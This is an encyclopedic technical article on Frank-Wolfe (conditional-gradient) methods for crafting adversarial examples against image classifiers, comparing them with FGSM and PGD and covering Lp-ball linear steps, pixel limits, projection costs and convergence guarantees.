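# Frank-Wolfe (Conditional-Gradient) Adversarial Attacks

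## Adversarial attacks as constrained optimization

A Frank-Wolfe attack is a method for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately altered so that a trained classifier gets them wrong. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images, and the alteration is usually too small to notice. An early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by shifting its colour values by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

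Finding such an input is a constrained optimization problem, in which the attacker tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible while changing the input by no more than a fixed amount. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, is another way to solve the same problem. The interesting question is whether it produces different results from PGD, especially on models trained to resist attack.

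### The attack problem

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs, images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072. Researchers scale every value to lie between 0 and 1. Let x₀ be an image the model classifies correctly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call x an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it, it lies within a distance ε of x₀, and it is still a valid image. The inputs the attacker may use form the threat set, usually a ball of radius ε around x₀. The difference δ = x − x₀ is the perturbation.

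In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that made the network predict it. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimized a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss. Most later attacks instead fix the maximum perturbation size ε in advance and look for the worst input within that limit.

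"Worst" needs a number that changes smoothly, because a label just jumps from one class to another and gives no slope to follow. Attackers therefore minimize a stand-in, the attack loss f. Write ℓ(x, y) for the classifier's own loss on label y, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label and sets f(x) = ℓ(x, y_target). An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and sets f(x) = −ℓ(x, y_true). Either way the problem is

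minimize f(x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of f, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to estimate it.

The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. The table lists the values of ε that Croce and Hein (2021) treat as usual in *Mind the Box* and shows how much each one allows a CIFAR-10 image to change.

| Norm | What ε limits | Usual ε | Ways to use all of it |
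|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any one value | 8/255 | move every value by 8 of the 255 brightness levels |
| L2 | the Euclidean length of δ | 0.5 | move every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by half its range |
| L1 | the sum of all the changes, ignoring signs | 12 | move every value by about one level, or take twelve values from 0 to 1 |

Limits on perturbation size are conventions that depend on the dataset. The usual L∞ limit is 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, and often 0.3 for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The limit is meant to be small enough that the true label does not change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

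The norm determines the shape of the ball. In three dimensions, the L∞ ball is a cube, the L2 ball is a solid sphere and the L1 ball is an octahedron. Moving from the center to a corner of the cube changes every value by ε, whereas moving to a corner of the octahedron changes only one. The limits on pixel values cut into all three shapes, and into the L1 ball most, because at ε = 12 its corners would change a single value by 12 when pixel values have a range of only 1. Croce and Hein showed that L1 attacks that apply the ball and the pixel limits one after the other cannot reach part of the threat set.

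### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and his co-authors began with a linear model. If its weights are w, a perturbation δ changes its score by the inner product of w and δ. With each coordinate limited to ε, the largest possible change comes from δ = ε·sign(w), and it equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of coordinates while ε stays put, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to one large effect. They guessed that neural networks are linear enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of w. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

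x = x₀ − ε·sign(∇f(x₀)).

FGSM computes only one gradient. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it fooled a network without special defences on 89.4% of the test images. But because the loss is curved, the gradient at x₀ approximates it well only near x₀, and FGSM jumps straight to the edge of the threat set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed and did not claim that it finds the best perturbation.

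The obvious repair is to take several shorter steps and compute a new gradient after each. A step may then end outside the threat set, and PGD deals with this by projection, which replaces the point with the nearest one inside. Writing P for the projection and α for the length of the step, the textbook or Euclidean form is

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ − α∇f(xₜ)),

and the signed form, which most papers mean when they speak of PGD under an L∞ limit, is

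xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ − α·sign(∇f(xₜ))).

Taking signs discards the gradient's magnitude, which makes α easier to choose. Projection is simple for the two most common threat sets. On the L∞ ball, it clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. On the L2 ball, it shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer than that.

PGD's reputation rests largely on experiments by Mądry and colleagues. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The consistency was unexpected because a neural network's attack loss is not convex, so a local search could get stuck at points of very uneven quality. They conjectured from these results that no attack relying only on gradients will do significantly better than PGD. The conjecture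 covers Frank-Wolfe attacks, which also rely only on gradients.

Later work weakened the conjecture but did not refute it. Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and compared it with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the margin was small. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the ordinary version that did best most often. Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the search rule, as Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 48.53% with a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a model is very confident, and an attack then fails for numerical reasons, whatever its step rule.

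### Robust models and how researchers test them

Adversarial training defends a model by attacking it at each stage of training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. The inner attack has to be strong. Goodfellow and his co-authors cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training against FGSM, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large ε had no resistance to PGD.

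A robust model is one that has undergone adversarial training, and its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under a given attack. The robust CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Scores have since risen. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 robust models and reports 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for the strongest on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still counts adversarial training as one of the two dominant approaches, along with cleaning up the input before classifying it.

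An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that robust accuracy under any attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure. Its public leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that need no tuning, none of which is a Frank-Wolfe attack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search. Each runs only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. When Croce and Hein tried the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

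### The method of Frank and Wolfe

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe developed their method at Princeton. Their 1956 paper, *An algorithm for quadratic programming*, presented it for minimizing a quadratic function under linear constraints. The method applies far more widely, and Martin Jaggi and Zaid Harchaoui called the paper's title "a strong understatement" (quoted in MacTutor's *Greedy Algorithms, Frank-Wolfe and Friends*). Evgeny Levitin and Boris Polyak generalized the method in 1966. After some further theory, few new results appeared for about 27 years (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022, *Conditional Gradient Methods*). Many then appeared around 2013, including Jaggi's stronger and more general convergence analysis.

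By then, machine learning had produced problems in which projection was the bottleneck, such as optimizing over matrices with a bounded nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). Projecting onto the set of such matrices requires a full singular value decomposition, while the Frank-Wolfe step that replaces projection needs only the leading pair of singular vectors.

An image with just two pixels illustrates that step. The L∞ threat set is then a square centred at x₀, and the attack loss is a surface over the square. The attacker measures the slope at the current point and approximates the whole surface by a plane with that slope. This plane is lowest at a corner of the square, or along a whole edge, including its corners, if the tilt is exactly parallel to one side. The attacker moves part of the way towards that corner and measures the slope again, which may now favour a different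 corner.

Finding the corner is the linear minimization step. If it returns the point vₜ, the move is

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)xₜ + γvₜ,

where the step size γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The straight line between two points of a square never leaves the square, and the same holds for any convex set, so there is nothing to project. A PGD attacker in the same landscape strides downhill, perhaps through the wall, and then moves back to the nearest point inside. And an attacker who starts at x₀ and walks all the way to the first corner, with γ = 1, has carried out FGSM.

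Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, were apparently the first to use the method to attack trained classifiers. They credit Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, with proposing Frank-Wolfe for robust training a year earlier. Chen and colleagues objected that PGD, which they call "aggressive", tends to finish at or near the boundary of the threat set and so makes larger changes than it needs. They expected the more "conservative" Frank-Wolfe step to do this less. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, still describe the use of these methods for attacks as limited.

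The method is also called "conditional gradient". Most authors use the two names interchangeably, but Braun and colleagues keep "Frank-Wolfe" for close relatives of the original method. The conjugate gradient method is a different algorithm with a similar name. It solves linear systems and unconstrained problems by combining each new gradient with earlier search directions, and it has no threat set or corners.

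A Frank-Wolfe attack is worth using if it finds errors that PGD misses or runs faster. If Mądry and colleagues are right, it should find very few such errors, because both attacks work from the same gradients. The best place to look for exceptions is a robust model, where PGD fails on many inputs. Avoiding projections, the classic argument for Frank-Wolfe, saves little time on L∞ and L2 balls, where a projection is much faster than the forward and backward pass that every gradient requires. On those sets, a Frank-Wolfe attack has to take fewer steps to be much faster.

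## The linear minimization step and the basic attack

With g for the gradient ∇f(xₜ), the linear approximation that the attacker minimizes is f(xₜ) + ⟨g, x − xₜ⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Only the term ⟨g, x⟩ depends on the choice of x. Writing x as x₀ + δ removes one more constant and leaves

minimize ⟨g, δ⟩ subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The Lp norm ‖δ‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of the terms |δᵢ|ᵖ. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 and L2 norms, and the L∞ norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. A formula solves the linear minimization problem for every p, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the solution.

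### Solutions for Lp balls

The formula comes from Hölder's inequality, which bounds an inner product by a product of two norms:

|⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

No δ in the ball can therefore bring ⟨g, δ⟩ below −ε‖g‖_q. To reach that value, each δᵢ must have the opposite sign to gᵢ, and |δᵢ|ᵖ must be proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power q. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, this makes |δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power q/p, which equals q − 1. Scaling the result so that it has norm ε gives

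δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent expression. The three norms that attackers normally use are special cases or limits of it:

- **L∞:** q is 1, the exponent is 0, and the gradient's magnitudes drop out. The solution is δ = −ε·sign(g), a corner of the cube.
- **L2:** q is 2 and the exponent is 1. The solution is δ = −εg/‖g‖₂, the negative gradient rescaled to length ε.
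- **L1:** q and the exponent both go to infinity, so every coordinate vanishes except the one with the largest gradient. If that is coordinate j, the solution sets δⱼ = −ε·sign(gⱼ) and leaves everything else at zero.

Take an input with three coordinates, the gradient g = (2, −1.2, 0.9) and ε = 0.5. The L1, L2 and L∞ norms of g are 4.1, 2.5 and 2.

| Ball | δ returned by the linear step | Change in the linear approximation from x₀ |
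|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 × 4.1 = −2.05 |
| L2 | (−0.4, 0.24, −0.18) | −0.5 × 2.5 = −1.25 |
| L1 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | −0.5 × 2 = −1 |

The L∞ ball gives the best objective value here only because, at equal ε, it contains the other two balls. A more useful comparison is how much of the gradient each solution keeps. The L2 step keeps the proportions between entries, while the L∞ step keeps only their signs, so it would return the same corner if the third entry of g were 0.0009 instead of 0.9. When a coordinate's gradient hovers around zero, the returned point can therefore jump to the opposite face of the cube from one step to the next.

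### The white-box algorithm

The white-box attack of Chen and colleagues adds momentum to the classic method, partly to steady these jumps. It starts at x₀ with m₋₁ = ∇f(x₀) and repeats three operations for T steps, counting from t = 0:

1. Update a running average of the gradients: mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)∇f(xₜ).
2. Take the linear minimization step with mₜ in place of the gradient. On the L∞ ball this gives vₜ = x₀ − ε·sign(mₜ).
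3. Move part of the way there: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ(vₜ − xₜ).

The output is the last iterate. Chen and colleagues chose the constants by grid search, using β = 0.9 for both datasets and a fixed step size γ of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.1 on ImageNet.

With β = 0.9, each new gradient enters the average with a weight of only 0.1. The average starts out equal to the first gradient, which still has a weight of 0.729 at the fourth step, compared with a combined weight of 0.271 for the three later gradients. Chen and colleagues' white-box attacks needed fewer than five steps on average, so unless the later gradients were much larger, momentum mostly made the attack repeat its first direction. They report that momentum speeds up convergence in practice, but they searched values of β from 0.1 to 0.99 and did not test zero, so their white-box results do not isolate its effect. Korotkova and Katrutsa ran the attack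 with and without momentum under L1 limits and saw no significant gain from it.

Even with momentum, a single full step (γ = 1) is FGSM. The first average is m₀ = β∇f(x₀) + (1 − β)∇f(x₀) = ∇f(x₀) for any β, so the step ends at x₀ − ε·sign(∇f(x₀)). With a smaller γ, a one-step attack is FGSM with ε replaced by γε.

### Comparison with signed PGD

Substituting the L∞ solution into the third operation and subtracting x₀ gives the update for the perturbation. Below it is the signed PGD update, where clip restricts each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε:

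Frank-Wolfe: δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)δₜ − γε·sign(mₜ)

Signed PGD: δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ − α·sign(∇f(xₜ)))

If α = γε and there is no momentum, Frank-Wolfe and PGD add the same signed step. Frank-Wolfe shrinks the old perturbation first, which guarantees that the sum stays inside the ball. PGD adds the step to the full old perturbation, then clips any part of the sum that falls outside the ball.

PGD also chooses its direction by solving a linear minimization problem, as Croce and Hein note in *Mind the Box*. Its signed step minimizes the linear objective over a small cube of radius α around the current iterate, while Frank-Wolfe applies the same formula to the full cube of radius ε around the original image.

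The shrinkage changes where a pixel ends up. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels, γ is 0.25 and α is 2 levels. If the gradient pushes a pixel upwards four times in a row, PGD moves it by 2, 4, 6 and then 8 levels, which is the limit. Frank-Wolfe moves it by 2, 3.5, 4.6 and 5.5. If the fifth push is downwards, PGD goes back to 6 levels, but Frank-Wolfe falls to 2.1 because the shrinkage and the signed step now act in the same direction. Pixels that receive conflicting pushes thus drift back towards their original values under Frank-Wolfe, whereas under PGD they stay near their current values. This pull towards x₀ is why Chen and colleagues expected smaller perturbations. It may not help to find errors, though, because a pixel that stays well inside its limit leaves some of the allowed change unused.

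### The perturbation as a weighted average

Because each Frank-Wolfe update is an average of two points, the whole attack collapses into a single formula. Write sₜ = vₜ − x₀ for the perturbation that the linear step returns at step t. The update is then δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γₜ)δₜ + γₜsₜ. Each later step multiplies the contribution of sₜ by another factor of (1 − γ), so after K steps its weight is

wₜ = γₜ(1 − γₜ₊₁)(1 − γₜ₊₂)⋯(1 − γ_(K−1)).

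Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, prove this for step sizes of the form c/(c + t), with c greater than 1. The standard choice is c = 2, which gives γₜ = 2/(t + 2). Each factor 1 − γᵢ is then i/(i + 2), and nearly everything in the product cancels:

(t+1)/(t+3) × (t+2)/(t+4) × ⋯ × (K−1)/(K+1) = (t+1)(t+2) / (K(K+1)).

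Multiplying by γₜ = 2/(t + 2) leaves

wₜ = 2(t + 1) / (K(K + 1)).

The weights grow in equal increments and add up to 1. For three steps they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. For ten steps, the first point returned has a weight of 1.8% and the last has 18.2%.

On the L∞ ball, every coordinate of every sₜ is either ε or −ε, except in the rare case where its gradient is exactly zero. A coordinate of the final perturbation can therefore reach its limit only if it had the same sign at every step. After two steps the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so a coordinate that changed from minus to plus equals ε/3. The final perturbation therefore partly shows how consistent the gradient was across steps. PGD's final perturbation does not show this, because clipping removes the amount by which each step overshot. On the L1 ball, the same formula adds at most one new nonzero coordinate to the perturbation per step. Braun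 and colleagues explain that most Frank-Wolfe methods build solutions this way, one extreme point at a time.

The first step size in this schedule is γ₀ = 1, so the first iterate is always the FGSM point, or its equivalent for another norm, and the starting point gets zero weight. A random start, which is common in PGD, therefore affects a Frank-Wolfe attack with this schedule only by determining where the first gradient is computed.

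With a constant γ, an attack that starts from x₀ still has a weight of (1 − γ)ᴷ on the original image after K steps, so no coordinate can move further than ε(1 − (1 − γ)ᴷ). With γ = 0.1, Chen and colleagues' setting for ImageNet, no pixel can change by more than 41% of ε in five steps, so the attack cannot reach the boundary in that time, regardless of the model's loss.

### Keeping pixel values in range

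The threat set so far has been only the ball, with no requirement that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues enforce these limits by clipping the iterate after each move. An exact method includes the limits in the linear step, so every later average is a valid image.

For L∞, the exact step is easy to compute because the ball and the pixel range are both boxes, so their intersection is also a box. Coordinate i can range from max(0, x₀ᵢ − ε) to min(1, x₀ᵢ + ε), and the solution sets it to whichever end gives the lower ⟨g, x⟩. Clipping the corner x₀ − ε·sign(g) to the pixel range gives the same point.

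For L2, the exact solution has the form clip(x₀ − λg), where clip now restricts values to the pixel range. The attacker follows the negative gradient, holds each pixel at its limit once it gets there, and continues with the rest until the perturbation has length ε. The only unknown is λ. *Faster First-Order Primal-Dual Methods for Linear Programming using Restarts and Sharpness* (2021) gives an algorithm for this kind of problem that takes time proportional to the number of coordinates. Each coordinate has a critical λ at which it hits its limit. The algorithm computes the perturbation's length at the median of these values, discards the half that this length rules out, and repeats on the other half.

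Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, arrived at the same calculation while solving a different problem. They wanted noise of a chosen size, but clipping reduced it. Their method finds the multiple of a given direction that has the right norm after clipping, without the usual binary search. When the direction is the negative gradient and the norm is L2, the result is the linear step over the ball and the pixel range.

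Rescaling cannot fix the L1 step, because the step changes a single value, and a larger multiple has no effect once that value reaches 0 or 1. Croce and Hein derived the exact solution, a greedy fill that sorts the coordinates by gradient size, moves each in turn to its pixel limit, and stops when the changes add up to ε. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coordinate can move by 0.5 on average. The fill should therefore change about 2ε coordinates, and Croce and Hein's exact calculation gives slightly more. At the usual ε of 12, this means at least 24 values instead of one.

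Suppose the earlier three-coordinate example starts from x₀ = (0.3, 0.9, 0.6). The first coordinate can decrease by at most 0.3, and the second can increase by at most 0.1. The table shows each perturbation and, after the semicolon, the resulting change in the linear approximation.

| Ball | Ordinary step, clipped afterwards | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.5); −1.17 | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.5); −1.17 |
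| L2 | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.18); −0.88 | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.39); −1.07 |
| L1 | (−0.3, 0, 0); −0.60 | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.1); −0.81 |

The loss from clipping becomes severe for L1 at realistic limits. A clipped L1 corner changes one value by at most 1, so a weighted average of such corners has an L1 norm of at most 1. If the limit is 12, a Frank-Wolfe attack that clips its corners this way can never use more than a twelfth of it.

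Clipping the corner before the move gives the exact L∞ step, but clipping the iterate after the move, as Chen and colleagues do, does not. In the example, the second pixel starts at 0.9 and has a value of 1.4 at the unclipped corner. With γ = 0.5, the iterate moves to 1.15 and is clipped to 1, so the pixel reaches its limit in one step. The exact step would clip the corner to 1 first and move the pixel halfway there, to 0.95. Clipping the iterate is still legitimate, since it never takes a pixel further from its original value. But it is a projection onto the pixel range, so the attack is no longer strictly projection-free, and the weighted-average formula no longer holds for the clipped pixels. At ε = 8/255, this affects only pixels that are nearly black or nearly white. It affects far more of an MNIST image, where most of the background is pure black and ε is 0.3.

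### What avoiding the projection saves

Combettes and Pokutta (2021) found that the literature often asserted the classic argument for avoiding projections without much detail, so they checked it set by set in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets*. Their findings for Lp balls, ignoring the pixel range, are as follows.

| Ball | Linear step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | take the signs | clip each coordinate |
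| L2 | divide by the norm | divide by the norm, if the point is outside |
| L1 | find the largest entry | find a threshold and shrink every entry by it |
| other p > 1 | apply the general formula | run an iterative method |

For L∞ and L2, they see "no significant advantage" in the linear step over projection. For L1, both operations take time proportional to the number of coordinates, but the constants differ, and the linear step was about 100 times faster in their tests on large random vectors. For other values of p, they knew of no specialized projection method and proposed an iterative method whose running time grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Frank-Wolfe saves the most computation for those norms, but attackers seldom use them.

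For the L1 ball, linear minimization has a smaller speed advantage over projection when pixels must also stay within their valid range. Croce and Hein's exact projection onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range takes O(d log d) time, and so does the greedy fill used for linear minimization if it first sorts all the gradient entries.

Woodstock (2025), in *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection*, showed that on any closed and bounded convex set in finite dimensions, projecting a sufficiently large negative multiple of the gradient gives a linear step of any desired precision. The linear step therefore never needs more computation than one multiplication and one projection. On the L∞ ball, a large enough multiple gives the exact linear step. In the running example without pixel limits, multiplying g by −0.6 gives (−1.2, 0.72, −0.54), and clipping to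 ±0.5 gives the corner (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5). So a single very long step of ordinary, unsigned PGD from x₀ also reaches the FGSM point, provided that no coordinate of the gradient is zero. Woodstock does not recommend computing linear steps this way, since direct formulas are faster.

The projection takes very little time compared with computing a gradient, even for L1, the slowest of the three common cases. Korotkova and Katrutsa timed L1 attacks on a vision transformer with 85.8 million parameters and 150,528 input coordinates. FGSM, which has no L1 projection, took 0.51 seconds, and one step of PGD took 0.52. Ten steps took 4.04 seconds with PGD, 4.79 with plain Frank-Wolfe and 3.89 with momentum Frank-Wolfe. Momentum only adds work, so the 0.9-second difference between the two Frank-Wolfe versions must be due to noise or implementation, and it is larger than the difference between PGD and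 either of them.

The same paper's timings on ResNet-56, a much smaller network, seem to show the opposite, but most of the hundredfold gap probably comes from how the attacks were implemented or timed. One Frank-Wolfe step took 1.27 milliseconds, one PGD step took 162, and FGSM took 154. FGSM and a single Frank-Wolfe step both compute one gradient and then do some trivial arithmetic, so they should take about the same time. The projection explains at most the 8 milliseconds between FGSM and PGD. The rest could have arisen, for instance, if one attack ran on large batches of images and the others on single images.

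## What the convergence guarantees say

A Frank-Wolfe attack can be much faster than PGD only by taking fewer steps. Convergence theorems give an upper limit only on the number of steps needed to get close to a stationary point, where no allowed direction lowers the attack loss f to first order. Because f is not convex for a neural network, a stationary point may be far from the worst input in the threat set, and the classifier may still label it correctly.

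### The Frank-Wolfe gap

The usual measure of how far a point x is from being stationary is its Frank-Wolfe gap. For a threat set X, it is

g(x) = max ⟨∇f(x), x − v⟩ over all v in X.

This is the largest decrease in f that the linear approximation at x predicts anywhere in the threat set. It is never negative, because v = x gives zero. It equals zero exactly when ⟨∇f(x), v − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every v in X. Since X is convex, every allowed direction from x points towards some v in X, so this condition is equivalent to x being stationary.

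The maximum occurs at the point that the linear minimization step returns, so the classic algorithm can compute the gap with one inner product. The momentum version needs a second linear minimization step to compute it, because its own step uses the averaged gradient.

On the L∞ ball, the gap has a simple formula. Write x = x₀ + δ and v = x₀ + s. The smallest possible value of ⟨∇f(x), s⟩ is −ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, by Hölder's inequality, and subtracting it from ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩ gives

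g(x) = ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ + ⟨δ, ∇f(x)⟩.

The sum splits by coordinate. Each coordinate contributes the size of its slope times the distance it can still move downhill before it reaches its limit. (This remains true if the threat set includes the limits on pixel values.) Suppose ε is 0.5, the gradient at the current point is (2, −1.2, 0.9), and the perturbation so far is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.1):

| Coordinate | Slope | Current δ | Distance left downhill | Contribution to the gap |
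|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The formula gives the same total, since 0.5 × 4.1 − 1.51 = 0.54. The first two coordinates are already at their downhill limits. The gap is zero only when every coordinate either is at its downhill limit or has zero slope.

The gap doesn't depend on the units of the input, because changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies distances by 255 and divides slopes by 255. It does depend on the units of the loss, so a gap of 0.1 means different things for different attack losses. Lacoste-Julien (2016) notes in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* that if f is convex on a convex region around x, the gap is at least f(x) minus the lowest value of f in that region. Braun and colleagues say f is often convex near a local minimum, but they stress that the gap is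 a local property and in general has no relation to the distance from the global minimum.

### The basic rate

The proof that the gap shrinks takes only a few lines. It assumes that f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The loss then cannot curve upwards too sharply:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Let D be the diameter of the threat set, the largest distance between any two of its points. A Frank-Wolfe step moves from xₜ to xₜ + γ(vₜ − xₜ), and ⟨∇f(xₜ), vₜ − xₜ⟩ is −g(xₜ), so

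f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γg(xₜ) + γ²LD²/2.

A large gap thus forces a large decrease in f, apart from a curvature penalty. But f can only fall so far. Let h₀ be the difference between f(x₀) and the lowest value of f in the threat set. Adding up the inequality over T steps cancels all the intermediate losses, and dividing by γT leaves

average gap ≤ h₀/(γT) + γLD²/2.

A small γ makes the first term large, and a large γ does the same to the second. The best compromise is γ = √(2h₀/(LD²T)), as long as this is at most 1, and it gives

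smallest gap ≤ average gap ≤ √(2h₀LD²/T).

The bound is therefore proportional to 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many steps.

Lacoste-Julien was the first to prove this rate for the standard algorithm with adaptive steps on non-convex functions. Dimitri Bertsekas had already shown that its limit points are stationary, but had not given a rate. Lacoste-Julien's version chooses each γ by line search or by a formula that uses the current gap, which gives the bound max(2h₀, C)/√(T + 1), where C can be LD² or a sharper measure of curvature. The fixed-step argument above uses the same main idea. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) presents a close variant with γ = 1/√(T + 1) and notes that the 1/√T rate is optimal, so better analysis of the same algorithm can improve only the constants.

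### The bound with momentum

Chen and colleagues' attack chooses its direction with a running average of gradients, so the basic proof doesn't apply directly. Chen and colleagues first bound how far the average can lag behind the current gradient. Consecutive iterates are at most γD apart, which means that the gradient changes by at most γLD per step. With a momentum parameter β, the accumulated lag is at most γLD/(1 − β). Aiming with the wrong gradient then costs at most D times the lag in each linear step. Carrying this extra cost through the proof gives

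smallest gap ≤ √(2C_β h₀LD²/T), where C_β = (3 − β)/(1 − β).

At β = 0.9, the value they used, C_β is 21. This makes the bound about 4.6 times as large as without momentum, so reaching the same guaranteed gap takes 21 times as many steps. At β = 0.99, the top of the range they searched, C_β is 201.

Part of the increase comes from a loose estimate. Without momentum (β = 0), C_β should be 1 but is 3, because the lemma about the lag drops a factor of β in its last line. Keeping that factor gives a constant of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 1 at β = 0. At β = 0.9, the paper's setting, the constant is 19, so the correction changes little there.

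The theorem cannot explain the speed-up that Chen and colleagues report from momentum. The proof treats any difference between the averaged gradient and the current one as error, but momentum could help in practice only if the average gave a better direction. They also prove a 1/√T rate for the black-box attack, which must estimate its gradients.

### Smoothness and ReLU networks

Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which output z when their input z is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so the gradient of a network built from these units also jumps wherever one of them switches on or off. No finite L can satisfy the smoothness assumption at those points.

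If the objective has a kink, the Frank-Wolfe gap can fail to measure progress. For example, f(z) = |z| on the interval from −1 to 1 has a kink at its minimum, z = 0. At z = 0.001, the slope is 1, so the linear approximation falls by 1.001 between there and −1. That decrease is the gap, but f is only 0.001 above its minimum. The gap stays above 1 for any nonzero z, however close to zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for neural networks in general. They defend it by citing a 2018 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, makes the loss much smoother. That finding concerns how the loss varies with the network's weights, while an attack varies the input. Chen and colleagues argue that it also applies to the input because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so the two play symmetric roles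 in the gradient calculation.

The argument is weak because a smoother loss can still have kinks. In a trained model, batch normalization only scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, which doesn't remove the ReLUs' kinks. The argument also doesn't seem to cover the MNIST experiments, since the description of that network lists convolutions, dense layers, max-pooling and ReLUs but no batch normalization. A better defence might be that an attack step crosses many tiny kinks, which together may behave like a smooth curve. That would justify treating L as an empirical quantity at the scale of a step, but the theorem still wouldn't apply.

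Recent theory removes the assumption by changing the measure of progress. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (Buzaglo and Kornowski, 2026) lists adversarial attacks among the problems that call for this. It uses a relaxed gap that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, which replaces the gradient at x with the weighted average of gradients within a distance r of x that makes the gap smallest. Near the kink of |z|, the slopes −1 and 1 can cancel in such an average, so the relaxed gap is zero, as it should be.

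The projection-free algorithm needs on the order of h₀D³G²/(rτ³) gradients to reduce the expected relaxed gap to a target τ, where G bounds the typical size of a gradient. No algorithm of the usual kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With exact gradients and a smooth loss, the basic rate needs only on the order of 1/τ² gradients, so the guarantee requires considerably more gradients when the loss has kinks. The algorithm also differs from the one attackers run because it carries out an inner loop of linear steps between gradients, and the number of these steps grows as 1/τ².

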